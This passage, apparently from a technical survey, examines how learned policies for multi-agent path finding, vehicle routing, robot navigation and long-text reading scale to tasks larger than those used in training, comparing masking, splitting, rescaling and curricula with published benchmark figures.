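In mazes 32 cells wide, the policy solved 93.5% of instances with 64 agents but only about half with 128. By the same formula, each agent's risk of failure was about 1 in 950 with 64 agents and 1 in 185 with 128. Doubling the density therefore made each agent about five times as likely to fail, while a tenfold larger team at constant density had made little difference.

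| Policy | Training method | Agents in training | Solved | Where it broke down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PRIMAL* | Reinforcement learning and imitation | 8 | Nearly all with 1,024, no obstacles | More than 8 on a small, cluttered map |
| Fine-tuned *MAPF-GPT* | Imitation | 32 (fine-tuning) | 524,288, no obstacles | 1,048,576 on the same map |
| Vyaltsev and colleagues | Imitation | Not comparable (mixed data) | 5,000 with 20% obstacles | 2,000 with 30% obstacles |
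| *PRIMAL3* | Reinforcement learning with expert guidance | 8–14 | 95% with 10,000, 20% obstacles | 128 in a small maze |

*STEAM* (2026) points out that local views can cause congestion, because agents may head for the same bottleneck before any of them can see the others. It leaves the policy unchanged but alters the map of path lengths that an agent receives, so that a route around the congestion looks shorter. The policy therefore gets information about distant crowding through an input it already uses.

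### What else contributes to the path-finding results

*PRIMAL3* does not test a restricted view alone, because its agents also receive features computed from the whole map, such as the number of bottlenecks on their route. Each agent also chooses up to two partners to exchange information with, based on where their paths overlap rather than how close the agents are. One partner has a planned path that conflicts with the agent's own, and the other has a path that runs the same way. When the conflict score counted only overlaps at the agent's current position, success in the 64-agent mazes fell from 93.5% to between 60.5% and 68%, depending on another setting.

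He and colleagues also removed parts of the system one after another in these mazes:

| Version | Instances solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 93.5% |
| Standard collision shield instead of the improved one | 88.0% |
| Also without expert guidance in training | 77.0% |
| Also without communication | 48.0% |
| Also without the map features | 23.5% |

A collision shield is a central procedure that replaces conflicting moves with safe ones, giving some agents priority over others. Every version here used one, so the test doesn't show how much of the success was due to the shield.

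Vyaltsev and colleagues left the shield out of their main comparison for this reason. Adding one changed the ranking of the methods and made the large version of *MAPF-GPT* worse in mazes with few agents. That policy's input includes its recent actions, and the researchers suggest that the actions substituted by the shield produced histories unlike those in training.

They also varied how many messages each agent could receive, counting its own. The network had trained with up to 13, because an agent can collide at the next step only with agents in the 12 closest cells. In mazes with 64 agents, the policy solved 87% of instances with 13 messages, 79% with eight, 58% with four and 6% when each agent received only its own. The rules of movement were enough to set a reasonable limit here without testing a range of values, though a slightly smaller limit would have reduced the share of instances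 solved only a little.

### Learned policies and central planners

In 2018, *PRIMAL* outperformed the central planners it was compared with on large, open maps, because those planners could not plan for more than a few hundred agents in the time allowed. Central planners have improved since. In *Local Guidance for Configuration-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025), planners based on the LaCAM method solved all 644 benchmark instances with 200 to 1,000 agents within 30 seconds each. LNS2, which repairs conflicts in an initial plan, failed on only one map, with 800 or more agents.

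He and colleagues found that LNS2 solved every instance on small random maps, where *PRIMAL3* solved 92% with 300 agents. LNS2 and an improved LaCAM also handled larger teams in mazes than any learned policy did. The tests with 1,000 or more agents did not include central planners.

Learned policies also tend to find longer paths. In mazes, the total cost of Vyaltsev and colleagues' solutions was on average 1.4 times that of a LaCAM planner's. A stronger argument for learned policies is that they can react at each step, while a central plan may take a lot of computation to revise when a robot is delayed or an obstacle appears.

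### Building a route one stop at a time

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest tour through a set of stops. In the capacitated vehicle routing problem, each stop also has a demand, and the vehicle has to return to the depot when it can't serve another stop. A solution is a sequence such as 0, 3, 5, 2, 0, 4, 1, 6, 0, where 0 is the depot.

*From Comparison to Selection* (Lassoued, Tertia and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard policy for routing tasks. An encoder turns every stop into an embedding once, at the start. At each step, a decoder combines a summary of the whole problem, the embedding of the last stop and the remaining capacity into a query. The decoder uses this query to score each unvisited stop whose demand still fits, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The reward for a complete route is minus its total length. Training makes the chosen stops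 more likely if the route is shorter than one built by an earlier copy of the policy, and less likely if it is longer.

The policy cannot undo a choice, so on 1,000 stops an early mistake can affect hundreds of later decisions. The inputs also change. When Lassoued and colleagues increased the number of stops from 20 to 100, keeping the vehicle's capacity and the range of demands fixed, the average distance to the nearest stop fell from 0.124 to 0.052 in a square of side 1, and the minimum number of trips rose from about 3 to 17. A policy trained on 20 stops was about twice as uncertain at each step, measured by the entropy of its choices, as one trained on 100. The summary of the problem, an average over all stops, also became nearly the same for every large instance.

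On 100 stops, the policy trained on 20 produced routes 5.2% longer than the policy trained on 100. On 20 stops, the policy trained on 100 produced routes 7.8% longer than the policy trained on 20, so a policy can also do worse on tasks smaller than those it was trained on. Sharpening the attention in proportion to the logarithm of the number of stops cut the 5.2% gap to 3.8% without retraining.

Another change, replacing the encoder's attention with an average over stops, cut the gap to 2.2%, even though the routes were longer than the standard policy's (25.7 compared with 25.4). The gap shrank because the reference, the version trained on 100 stops, had also become worse. Gaps are therefore comparable only if they use the same reference.

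### Gaps from 1,000 to 100,000 stops

Early attempts to limit the view kept a policy that sees every stop and added a second, local one. *Towards Generalizable Neural Solvers for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2023) describes ELG, which combines a global policy that scores stops using the whole problem with a local policy that uses only the neighbourhood of the current stop. The local policy should transfer better because small neighbourhoods look similar in problems of different sizes. INViT (2024) went further and restricted the choice of next stop to nearby ones.

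*Learning to Reduce Search Space for Generalizable Neural Routing Solver* (Zhou, Wang and Lin, 2025) presents L2R, a system that replaces the distance rule with a learned one. L2R first removes the longest 10% of links from each stop. At every step, a small network then scores the remaining stops using distance, demand and remaining capacity, and keeps the best 20 for the travelling-salesman problem or the best 50 for routing vehicles with limited capacity. A larger network picks the next stop from these. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together on problems with 100 stops.

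The table shows how much longer each policy's tours were than those of LKH3, a leading conventional solver, for stops spread evenly over a square. All the policies were trained on problems with 100 stops. POMO is a widely used policy with a full view, and LEHD was trained on near-optimal tours.

| Policy | Training method | Limit on choices | 1,000 stops | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
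| POMO | Reinforcement learning | None | 40.6% | 72.1% | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| ELG | Reinforcement learning | Added local policy | 11.3% | 18.1% | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| INViT | Reinforcement learning | Near stops | 6.7% | 6.8% | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| LEHD | Imitation | None | 3.1% | 15.5% | 27.2% | Out of memory |
| *BQ-NCO* | Imitation | Nearest 250 | 2.3% | 14.3% | 25.0% | Out of memory |
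| L2R | Reinforcement learning | 20, chosen by a network | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The policies trained by imitation did best at 1,000 stops but deteriorated quickly on larger problems. The results for INViT and L2R hardly changed over a hundredfold increase in stops, and L2R's gap was still only about 5% at 10 million stops, though that run took 96 hours. *BQ-NCO* shows that limiting the number of stops visible to the policy does not guarantee this stability. Its policy could see 250 stops, more than in training, and these were closer together in larger problems. INViT and L2R show their policies fewer stops and also rescale the coordinates, which probably explains part of the difference.

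### The effect of the restriction by itself

The policies in the table differ in many ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of letting a policy see only the nearest stops. To test that effect separately, Zhou and colleagues retrained LEHD with this restriction and left the other training settings unchanged. The table shows the excess length of the retrained policy's tours.

| Stops visible | 100 stops | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | Time for the 1,000-stop tests |
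|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 1.6 min |
| Nearest 50 | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 4.9 s |
| Nearest 20 | 3.1% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 11.1% | 3.7 s |

The restriction made LEHD about 20 times as fast, but its tours were worse at every problem size, and the drop in quality grew with the total number of stops even though the number of visible stops, k, stayed the same. When the researchers restricted the original LEHD at deployment alone, its tours were worse only if k was too small, and the k needed varied with the size of the problem. POMO followed the same pattern.

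These results agree with the earlier tests of *BQ-NCO* at 1,000 stops, where a mask saved a lot of time but barely changed the tours. For routing, there is stronger evidence that a restriction lets a policy run on problems that would otherwise exceed the computer's memory or take too long than that it improves the policy's choices.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of L2R that ranks stops by distance but is otherwise the same. The table compares the excess length of this version, L2R and INViT on two standard benchmarks.

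| Policy | 33 travelling-salesman problems | 10 vehicle routing problems |
|---|---|---|
| INViT | 11.1% | 24.3% |
| L2R with distance ranking | 9.0% | 13.1% |
| L2R with learned ranking | 8.6% | 11.6% |

Most of L2R's lead over INViT therefore did not come from the learned ranking. On the vehicle routing problems, the ranking accounted for only 1.5 points of the 12.7-percentage-point lead.

Results on individual travelling-salesman problems also differ widely from the average. Zhou and colleagues give individual results for ten of the 33, and the learned ranking did better on all ten, by 4 points on average. The overall difference is only 0.4 points, so distance ranking must have done better on the other 23, by about 1.2 points on average.

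### Gains from added search

Many published results include a search that improves the finished route. One method repeatedly cuts out sections of the route, lets the policy rebuild them and keeps any improvement. The table shows L2R's excess length and time per problem with and without this search.

| Method | 1,000 stops | 10,000 stops | 100,000 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2R, one pass | 4.5% in 0.05 s | 4.8% in 4 s | 4.8% in 1.8 min |
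| L2R, 1,000 rounds of rebuilding | 1.7% in 25 s | 2.6% in 3.8 min | 3.0% in 15.5 min |
| LKH3 | Reference, 1.7 min | Reference, 33 min | Reference, 25 h |

At 1,000 stops, the search removes more than half of the gap but takes about 500 times as long as a single pass. It also helps unrestricted policies. With 1,000 rounds of rebuilding, LEHD's gap fell from 3.1% to 0.7% at 1,000 stops and from 27.2% to 12.5% at 10,000. A restricted policy with search should therefore be compared with an unrestricted policy that also uses it.

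SIL, a policy trained on 1,000 stops, did worse than L2R despite being trained on larger problems. In one pass on 100,000 stops, SIL produced tours 18.0% longer than LKH3's, compared with 4.8% for L2R. The two systems also differ in method, so this result does not show that larger training tasks are worse in general.

### When the nearest stops mislead

Suppose three clusters of stops lie in a line and the vehicle starts in the first. The middle cluster has 60 stops, and the shortest tour visits half of them on the way out and half on the way back. If the policy's input includes only the 20 nearest unvisited stops, it includes none from the third cluster until fewer than 20 remain in the middle one, so the vehicle has to visit at least 41 of the 60 on the way out.

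Zhou and colleagues measured the harm from keeping only the links between each stop and its nearest neighbours. They used LKH-3, which normally came within 0.1% of the best known tour on 13 benchmark problems. With 20 neighbours, its tours were 15.6% too long on average, and with ten, 26.9%. In one problem with 1,400 stops, the excess was 54% even with 20 neighbours. This restriction is harsher than L2R's because it is fixed in advance, whereas L2R's mask ignores visited stops and so makes more distant ones available as the route progresses.

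Hiding the best next stop in even a few steps can lengthen a route. In a problem with 2,103 stops, distance ranking kept the best next stop visible in 94.5% of steps and the learned ranking in 95.1%, a difference of only 12 steps. Yet the excess length was 20.5% with distance ranking and 8.1% with the learned ranking. One forced detour can leave isolated stops behind, and the vehicle has to come back for them later.

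Uneven layouts are harder for L2R too. With 5,000 stops, its tours were 4.7% too long when the stops were spread evenly, 6.1% when they formed clusters and 9.5% when the layout had a large empty area. On those two uneven layouts, INViT's tours were 8.2% and 11.5% too long, and ELG's were more than 20% too long on both.

Distance also doesn't reflect other constraints. A nearby stop may have a demand too large for the remaining capacity, and a distant customer may accept deliveries only for the next hour. On problems with such time limits and 1,000 to 10,000 stops, L2R's routes were between 8% and 9.4% longer than a conventional solver's. Routes from the best of three other learned policies were 16% longer than the solver's at 1,000 stops and 26% longer at 10,000.

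### Learned policies and conventional routing solvers

On the travelling-salesman problem, L2R was faster than LKH3, but LKH3 found shorter tours at every size tested. When vehicles had limited capacity, L2R's routes on the largest problems were shorter than those of HGS, a leading conventional solver, by 0.6% with 50,000 stops and 1.6% with 100,000. With 100,000 stops, L2R took 2 minutes in a single pass, while HGS ran for 6 hours.

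The stops in these problems were evenly spread, and L2R was compared with the routes HGS found in its allotted time, not with the shortest possible routes. On the ten vehicle routing benchmarks, which have 3,000 to 30,000 stops, L2R's routes were 11.6% longer than the reference solutions after one pass and 8.1% longer after 1,000 rounds of rebuilding.

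## Splitting or rescaling a large task to the size used in training

A developer can change the task that the policy receives instead of hiding objects. They can split a large task into pieces no larger than the training tasks, or rescale its measurements to fall within the training range. Some of the routing systems do both by rebuilding a route one section at a time and rescaling the stops' coordinates.

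### Waypoints for a short-range policy

A robot that can reliably drive 10 metres can cross a large building if a planner gives it a series of nearby goals. *PRM-RL* (Faust, Ramirez and colleagues, 2017) combines a short-range policy with a probabilistic roadmap, a network of random points on a map, linked where the robot can travel between them.

1. The policy learns to reach nearby goals on a simulated office map less than 25 metres long. Its input is the distance and direction to the goal, plus 64 laser readings with a range of 5 metres.
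2. For each new building, the software scatters points over the floor plan, up to 0.4 per square metre. The policy then tries to drive between every two points that are within 10 metres of each other, 20 times in simulation. The software adds a link if the success rate passes a threshold of 85%.
3. To make a trip, the software finds the shortest route through the roadmap and gives the policy the first waypoint as its goal. Once the robot is within half a metre, the next waypoint becomes the goal.

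A larger building adds waypoints to a trip but barely changes the policy's inputs, because the next waypoint is always close and the laser range is fixed. *PRIMAL* similarly limited changes in its policy's inputs by capping the distance to the goal, but waypoints also lead the robot around walls.

The three test buildings were 12 to 52 times as large as the training map. The robot completed between 38% and 56% of its trips in them, compared with 8% to 18% for a roadmap and controller based on straight lines. Its longest successful trip was 216 metres, through 45 waypoints. It completed only 50% of its trips on the training map, so unfamiliar buildings were probably not the main cause of failure.

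Faust and colleagues also trained a simulated drone to carry a hanging load, using only positions within 1 metre of the goal. With waypoints, it flew more than a kilometre through a model city and kept the load's swing within the limit. The city was 63 million times as large as the training space, but this ratio is a poor measure of difficulty because the policy flew only one short link between waypoints at a time.

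In *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL*, Francis, Faust and colleagues (2019) used a better short-range policy and tested it in the same three buildings and in a complex of four connected buildings.

| Test in simulation | Trips completed |
|---|---|
| Three buildings, policy without waypoints | 8.5% |
| Three buildings, sparse roadmap (0.4 points per square metre, 90% threshold) | 86.5% |
| Three buildings, dense roadmap (1 point per square metre, 100% threshold) | 91.7% |
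| Four-building complex, trips of up to 100 metres | 82.3% |
| Four-building complex, trips of up to 1,000 metres | 57.3% |

Most of the improvement over the 2017 results came from the better policy, since the sparse roadmap was about as dense as the original one. The low score without waypoints doesn't measure distribution shift alone, because without a map the policy can get stuck behind a wall even when its goal is at a familiar distance.

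### Errors that add up between waypoints

If links fail independently, the chance of completing a trip is the product of their success rates. Francis and colleagues estimate that a link with 20 successes in 20 attempts has a true success rate of about 95.5%, and a link with 18 successes about 86.3%. Over a typical trip of about ten links, these rates give trip success rates of 62% and 22%. Completing 90% of such trips would require a success rate of 99% per link, and confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 attempts without a failure.

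Even careful estimates for each link can overstate the success rate for the whole trip. From the simulated attempts, Faust and colleagues expected the robot to complete more than 90% of its trips, about twice the actual rate. One reason is that the policy did not have to stop at its goal, so the robot was still moving when it received the next waypoint. Splitting the task had therefore created a small distribution shift where the links met. The drone stopped at every waypoint and had no failures of this kind, but its flights took longer.

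A waypoint can also be badly placed. The roadmap does not change after it is built, so a new wall can make a link impassable. The system does not replan either, so a robot that swerves around a pedestrian and ends up closer to a later waypoint still has to go back to the one it missed. With 40 simulated pedestrians, the success rate fell to 53.1%. At one site, curtains behind a glass wall shifted the robot's estimate of its position by half a metre, and the robot drove dangerously close to the wall.

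Testing links more strictly removes some of the bad ones. In one real office, robots completed 3 of 8 trips with a sparse roadmap and 11 of 13 with a dense one that required a 100% success rate for each link, though these samples are small. Building a roadmap can also take a lot of computation. The roadmap for the four-building complex took four days on 300 parallel workers.

### Reaching distant goals without waypoints

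Some policies trained on nearby goals can reach distant ones without a planner. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) call this horizon generalisation and prove when it occurs.

The main condition is that the policy takes the same action towards a distant goal as towards a waypoint on the best route to it. Myers and colleagues call this planning invariance. For example, if the best route to an office starts at the left-hand door, the policy should turn left whether its goal is the office or the door.

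The proof works by repeatedly doubling the distance the policy can handle. Suppose the policy acts perfectly for all goals within 10 metres, and the new goal is nearly 20 metres away. The halfway point is less than 10 metres away, so the policy can reach it. Planning invariance means the policy takes the same actions when given the final goal as when given the halfway point. The same argument extends the range from 20 metres to 40, and so on.

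One way to build in planning invariance is to train a network to estimate travel distances $d$ and choose the action that leaves the shortest distance to the goal. The network's design guarantees that

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$$

for any start $s$, waypoint $w$ and goal $g$. This is the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through $w$ cannot be shorter than the direct route. The distance from $s$ to $g$ may differ from the distance back, as it would on a one-way street.

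The policy must also succeed at all nearby goals from every starting point in the space, including places close to the distant goal. The theorem therefore covers new pairs of start and goal but not new places, such as unfamiliar rooms in a larger building. Planning invariance alone does not guarantee success either. A policy that moves at random is perfectly invariant because it ignores its goal, but it often misses even nearby goals.

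Real policies only approximate these conditions. Myers and colleagues measured $\eta$, the share of the success rate that remains when the distance doubles. In a simple navigation task, it was about 0.8 for a method with the triangle inequality built in and about 0.5 for several others. If the policy always succeeds at the training distance and $\eta$ stays constant, the success rate at 16 times that distance is 41% for $\eta = 0.8$ and 6% for $\eta = 0.5$. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 metres away, and no method kept its full success rate at longer distances.

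The same idea can be used to test whether a planner is worth adding. If a policy does much better with waypoints than with the final goal alone, it is not planning-invariant, and a planner will help.

### Reading a long text in pieces

A language model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about long texts using a window of about 8,000 tokens. The model reads the text in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens. For each chunk, it receives the question, the chunk and its notes so far, then writes new notes of up to 1,024 tokens that replace the old ones. After the last chunk, it answers the question using only its notes. An agent that takes actions could work the same way, reading its latest actions and their results instead of a chunk of text.

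Yu and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts per question. The reward $R_i$ for attempt $i$ depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Every set of notes written during that attempt gets the same credit,

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} R_j,$$

so training makes the notes from better-than-average attempts more likely. The training texts had about 30,000 tokens at first and up to 60,000 later.

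The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three systems based on the same 14-billion-weight model. The ordinary model could take in at most 120,000 tokens.

| Length of text (tokens) | Chunks | *MemAgent* | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with the eight most similar articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 2 | 80.5% | 75.0% | 78.1% |
| 56,000 | 12 | 83.6% | 54.7% | 81.3% |
| 448,000 | 90 | 79.7% | 10.9% | 77.3% |
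| 896,000 | 180 | 75.8% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| 3,500,000 | 700 | 71.1% | – | 64.8% |

*MemAgent*'s score fell by only about 12 percentage points as the texts grew from 56,000 to 3.5 million tokens. Each score comes from 128 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The test texts were made like most of the training texts, with a few relevant encyclopedia articles among many distractors, so the test measures how the model handles longer texts but not different material. Without reinforcement learning, the same reading procedure scored higher than the ordinary model but still got much worse as the texts grew.

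The last column is close to a nearest-k mask that selects by similarity to the question instead of distance. This mask did nearly as well as *MemAgent* on texts of up to 896,000 tokens. With two articles instead of eight, the score was 57.0% on the shortest texts and 48.4% on the longest. Some questions need a fact from an article that hardly resembles them. For example, one asks where the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based, but the article with the answer is about the director and does not mention the film. A model that reads everything in order can find the director's name first and then look for it.

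### Information lost between pieces

Splitting the text keeps each input at its training length, but the model still rewrites its notes more times when the text is longer. The training texts had at most 12 chunks, while the longest test texts had 700. If a fact has a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has an 89% chance of surviving 12 but less than a 0.1% chance of surviving 700.

Yu and colleagues describe a failure of this kind. The model was asked where a singer's former employer has its headquarters. By the 60th chunk, its notes had filled up with irrelevant facts. It found the headquarters in chunk 289 but added the fact at the end of its notes, where the length limit cut it off. In chunk 433, it found out which company the singer had worked for, but its notes no longer contained the location, and it answered incorrectly.

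In *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents*, Li, Yeh and Li (2026) measured two possible causes of such failures: the model may never write down the answer, or it may write it down and lose it later. They ran the *MemAgent* procedure on a standard model, apparently without the reinforcement-learning step, so their scores are not comparable with those above. The share of answers the model wrote in its notes stayed roughly constant as texts got longer, but at 896,000 tokens, less than 30% of those answers remained in the final notes.

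Their remedy is to divide the notes into four blocks and rewrite only the one that has gone unchanged the longest. This needs no training and keeps the total length of the notes the same. At 896,000 tokens, 74% of the recorded answers survived, and the score rose from 21.6% to 49.7%. Most of the gain in survival is what one would expect from fewer rewrites. If every rewrite were equally risky and the facts were spread evenly through the text, rewriting each block a quarter as often would raise survival from just under 30% to about two thirds.

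Reinforcement learning also reduces the loss, but *InfoMem* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer cannot distinguish a correct attempt with concise notes from one whose notes are full of irrelevant facts. Those facts may do no harm over 12 chunks, so training on short texts does little to discourage them. Over hundreds of chunks, they take up space that the model needs.

Another weakness is that the model reads the text only once. As *Realize What Matters* (2026) notes, it cannot return to an earlier passage when a later one changes what matters. Searching old notes does not solve this, according to *MemReread* (2026), because the search cannot find facts the model didn't write down. That paper proposes rereading the text instead, which takes more computation.

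*MemDuet* (2026) reduces the number of rewrites. The model first checks many chunks in parallel and marks those that may require changing the notes. It then updates the notes from the first chunk that passes a second check, and re-evaluates the later chunks using the new notes. This protects the notes from irrelevant chunks, but the model could still miss a fact that appears before the passage that makes it relevant, as in the question about the singer.

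### Converting measurements to dimensionless numbers

Rescaling suits tasks that grow because the system itself gets bigger. By Buckingham's Pi theorem, any physical law can be written in terms of dimensionless numbers, which are combinations of quantities whose units cancel. Two systems with the same dimensionless numbers behave the same way, whatever their size. In *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025) used this to run trained policies on larger and smaller machines without retraining.

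Take a running robot with legs of length $l$ and speed $v$. With gravity $g$, these give the dimensionless speed

$$\tilde v = \frac{v}{\sqrt{g\,l}} .$$

Suppose that the policy was trained on a robot with legs 0.25 metres long, and the new robot has the same shape and density but legs 1 metre long. At 4 metres per second, the large robot has a dimensionless speed of 1.28. The small robot has the same value at 2 metres per second, so the software halves the measured speed before the policy receives it. The other quantities follow the same principle:

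| Quantity | Large robot compared with small one | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the body | 4 times | Divide by 4 before input |
| Speed | 2 times | Divide by 2 before input |
| Turning rate of a joint | Half | Multiply by 2 before input |
| Torque (turning force) at a joint | 256 times | Multiply the policy's output by 256 |

Torque is proportional to mass times gravity times length, and the large robot has 64 times the mass and 4 times the length. Time scales as well, so a policy that acted 20 times per second on the small robot should act 10 times per second on the large one.

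Pascoa and colleagues compared rescaled policies with unchanged ones on a simulated pendulum, a real pendulum and a simulated two-legged runner. On machines that were truly similar to the original, the rescaled policies performed as well as they had on the original. The simulated pendulums ranged from a tenth to ten times the original mass and length. The runner's mass and leg length ranged only from half to double the original values, and the real pendulum was between 0.31 and 0.44 metres long, so there is still little evidence on how well rescaling works for complex machines many times the training size.

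### Systems that are not truly similar

Exact similarity requires every relevant property to scale correctly. The large robot's motors would have to be 256 times as strong, and the stiffness and damping of its joints would have to scale to match. Few real machines meet all these conditions.

Pascoa and colleagues also tested machines that were not exactly similar, for example by changing the runner's body length without changing its legs to match. The rescaled policy was no longer guaranteed to be optimal, but it worked on a wider range of bodies than the unchanged policy did. The direction of the mismatch mattered. Motors stronger than necessary did no harm because the policy did not use the extra torque, and a longer body was less likely to flip over than a shorter one.

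Rescaling can also misrepresent the task, even when it brings the inputs back into the training range. The map for 1,000 pursuers is about 16 times as wide as the training map, so dividing every distance by 16 would bring them all into that range. But the sensor would still reach only 10 metres, or about 0.6 metres after rescaling. A target 130 metres away would appear to be about 8 metres away, close enough to detect. The policy might then stop approaching and turn its sensor towards a target far out of range.

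A travelling-salesman problem does not have this difficulty. Multiplying all the coordinates by 16 makes every tour 16 times as long, so the shortest tour stays the shortest. But rescaling does not reduce the number of stops.

### Resizing game maps

Some networks need a map of a fixed size. Developers can crop a larger map or shrink it like a picture, but shrinking distorts the layout. In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scale Flexibility in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Lemos, Vieira and colleagues (2024) instead used spatial pyramid pooling, which divides any map into a fixed number of areas and summarises each one. A four-by-four division always gives 16 areas, each covering 4 cells of an 8-by-8 map or 64 cells of a 32-by-32 map.

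The researchers first tested this in a strategy game against a strong scripted opponent. They trained one agent on maps 8, 16 and 24 cells wide, and others on a single size. The score was the number of wins in 100 games, with draws counting half. On an unseen map 32 cells wide, the agent trained on all three sizes scored 53, while the one trained only on the 24-cell map scored 65. The summary went only to the network that estimates how good a position is, which is used in training, so these results are not evidence about resized inputs in play. The network that chose the actions could already process maps of any size.

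A simpler game tested the summary more directly. An agent had to walk around a U-shaped path to a goal without falling into holes, and the network that chose its actions received the summary. All the maps had the same layout at different scales. After training on an 8-by-8 map, the agent always took the shortest path on that map, but its actions looked random on a 16-by-16 map. After training on a 24-by-24 map, most of its actions carried over correctly to a 48-by-48 map, although it often failed to reach the goal even on the 24-by-24 map.

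Lemos and colleagues also trained a network on the 8-by-8 map and measured how much its summary of the same route changed with map size. Doubling each side of the map from 8 to 16 changed the summary by 51.7 units, while doubling each side from 24 to 48 changed it by only 2.9. They suggest that very small maps contain too little variety for the network to learn features that work at other scales.

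## Choosing between restricting the view and training for larger tasks

Masking, splitting and rescaling all let developers keep the training tasks small. The alternative is to enlarge those tasks until they match or approach the size expected in use. A policy trained on large tasks needs no mask, so it can use distant information to search an area or divide up targets. It also learns about events that never happen in small tasks, such as a hidden target coming into view.

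Training tasks may not need to be as large as the final task. *NeuRIO* (2026) trained a network to estimate how robots in a team move relative to each other, then tested it on real teams of ten. The position error was 58.4 centimetres after training with at most three robots, 18.1 with at most five and 14.6 with at most seven. The last figure was close to the result of training with up to ten. However, this network only makes estimates, whereas a policy's actions affect its later inputs, so a policy could need larger training tasks.

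### The cost of training with many agents

Simulating a large task takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 pursuers and 1,000 targets instead of four of each, an unmasked policy processes 62,500 times as many pursuer-target pairs at every step. Each step yields experience from only 250 times as many pursuers, so the computation per unit of experience rises about 250-fold. A mask with k = 4 would keep it roughly constant.

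Learning can also fail outright. MAPPO, a standard method, trains agents using a central network that estimates returns from the full state. Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that MAPPO failed with only eight agents in grid worlds where agents had to reach a set of targets, even after 2 billion interactions. A shared reward makes it hard to tell which agent's action helped, and every agent's situation keeps changing as the others learn. These problems may also have affected Hsu and colleagues' weak policy for up to 20 pursuers and targets.

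The deployment size may also be unknown, or may change after training. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) notes that methods with a central network of this kind typically handle a few dozen agents at most and need retraining whenever the number changes. The paper trained one policy for each of two building types, in 26.7 minutes total, and used them in systems of 7 to 1,000 agents. This worked in a problem where each agent's state evolves independently of the others'.

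A full view may also be less useful in a large population. Hu and colleagues observe that interactions often become sparser and more local as populations grow. In such tasks, a full view would add the least useful information at the largest population sizes, where training takes the most compute.

### Random sizes and growing teams

The simplest way to train for many sizes is to draw the size of each training task at random. *Scalable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Hyper Scale Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2024) warns that a very wide range at the start can make the training updates too noisy for the policy to learn efficiently. It therefore uses a curriculum (a planned sequence of training tasks) in which each stage lowers the minimum size and raises the maximum. For example, the number of robots might range from 8 to 12 at first, then 5 to 30, then 2 to 100. Each range includes the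 previous one, so the policy keeps practising on sizes it has already learned.

Another kind of curriculum adds agents in stages. An early example is Evolutionary Population Curriculum (EPC). Long, Zhou and colleagues tested it in games where every agent could observe everything (*Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). In one game, wolves hunt sheep looking for grass. Training started with three sheep and two wolves, and the numbers doubled three times, to 24 sheep and 16 wolves.

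At each doubling, the simplest version copies every agent and continues training, with each copy learning separately. However, the agents that do best in a small population may not adapt best to a larger one, so EPC keeps several groups of each species. With two groups of sheep, there are three ways to form a double-sized flock: two copies of either group, or one of each. There are also three ways to form a wolf pack, which makes nine combinations of flock and pack. EPC trains all nine, scores the resulting flocks and packs against various opponents, and carries the best two of each into the next stage.

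With six sheep and four wolves, simple copying did about as well as training from scratch, but its advantage grew with the population. With 24 sheep and 16 wolves, EPC's sheep earned ten times the reward of the best sheep trained without a curriculum when both faced EPC's wolves. EPC also beat simple copying, but some of this gain may come from extra computation, because EPC used about 1.55 million training episodes across all its parallel games, compared with 250,000 for simple copying.

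Long and colleagues then doubled the largest populations again without retraining. EPC's agents did better than those from simple copying or direct training. The scores were relative to the other methods, so they do not show how much performance fell.

### Fewer agents are not always easier

Later work questioned whether a curriculum should start with few agents. In *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum*, Zhao, Li and Pajarinen (2022) used a task in which eight agents cover eight landmarks and earn nothing until they cover at least four. A curriculum that started with few agents failed completely because small teams hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. Choosing the team size at random worked well, partly because the teams averaged about 11 agents.

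Zhao and colleagues' own method chooses sizes at which the policy still has something to learn. For each number of agents $n$, it measures

$$L(n) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[(R - V(s))^2\right],$$

where $R$ is the return the agents actually received from state $s$ and $V(s)$ is the return the network predicted. A large error suggests that the policy is still changing at that size. The method moves training towards sizes with large errors until the average return passes a threshold, then moves towards the target size. It learned faster than a version that favoured sizes with high returns. A high return can be a poor guide, since with enough agents even random movement covers all the landmarks and there is little left to learn. The target tasks had only five to ten agents, so the results say little about teams of hundreds.

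*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) uses a different schedule for teams of more than four. It trains two agents together, then adds others one at a time, keeping the earlier agents' policies fixed. Each newcomer therefore learns among teammates whose behaviour does not change, but the earlier agents never adapt to the newcomers.

### Training across many maps

Varying the training maps is another way to prepare a policy for larger ones. In *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which two pursuers chase an evader through a network of linked places (nodes). For training, they made a coarse and a fine network from each of 76 generated maps. These 152 networks averaged 152 nodes each.

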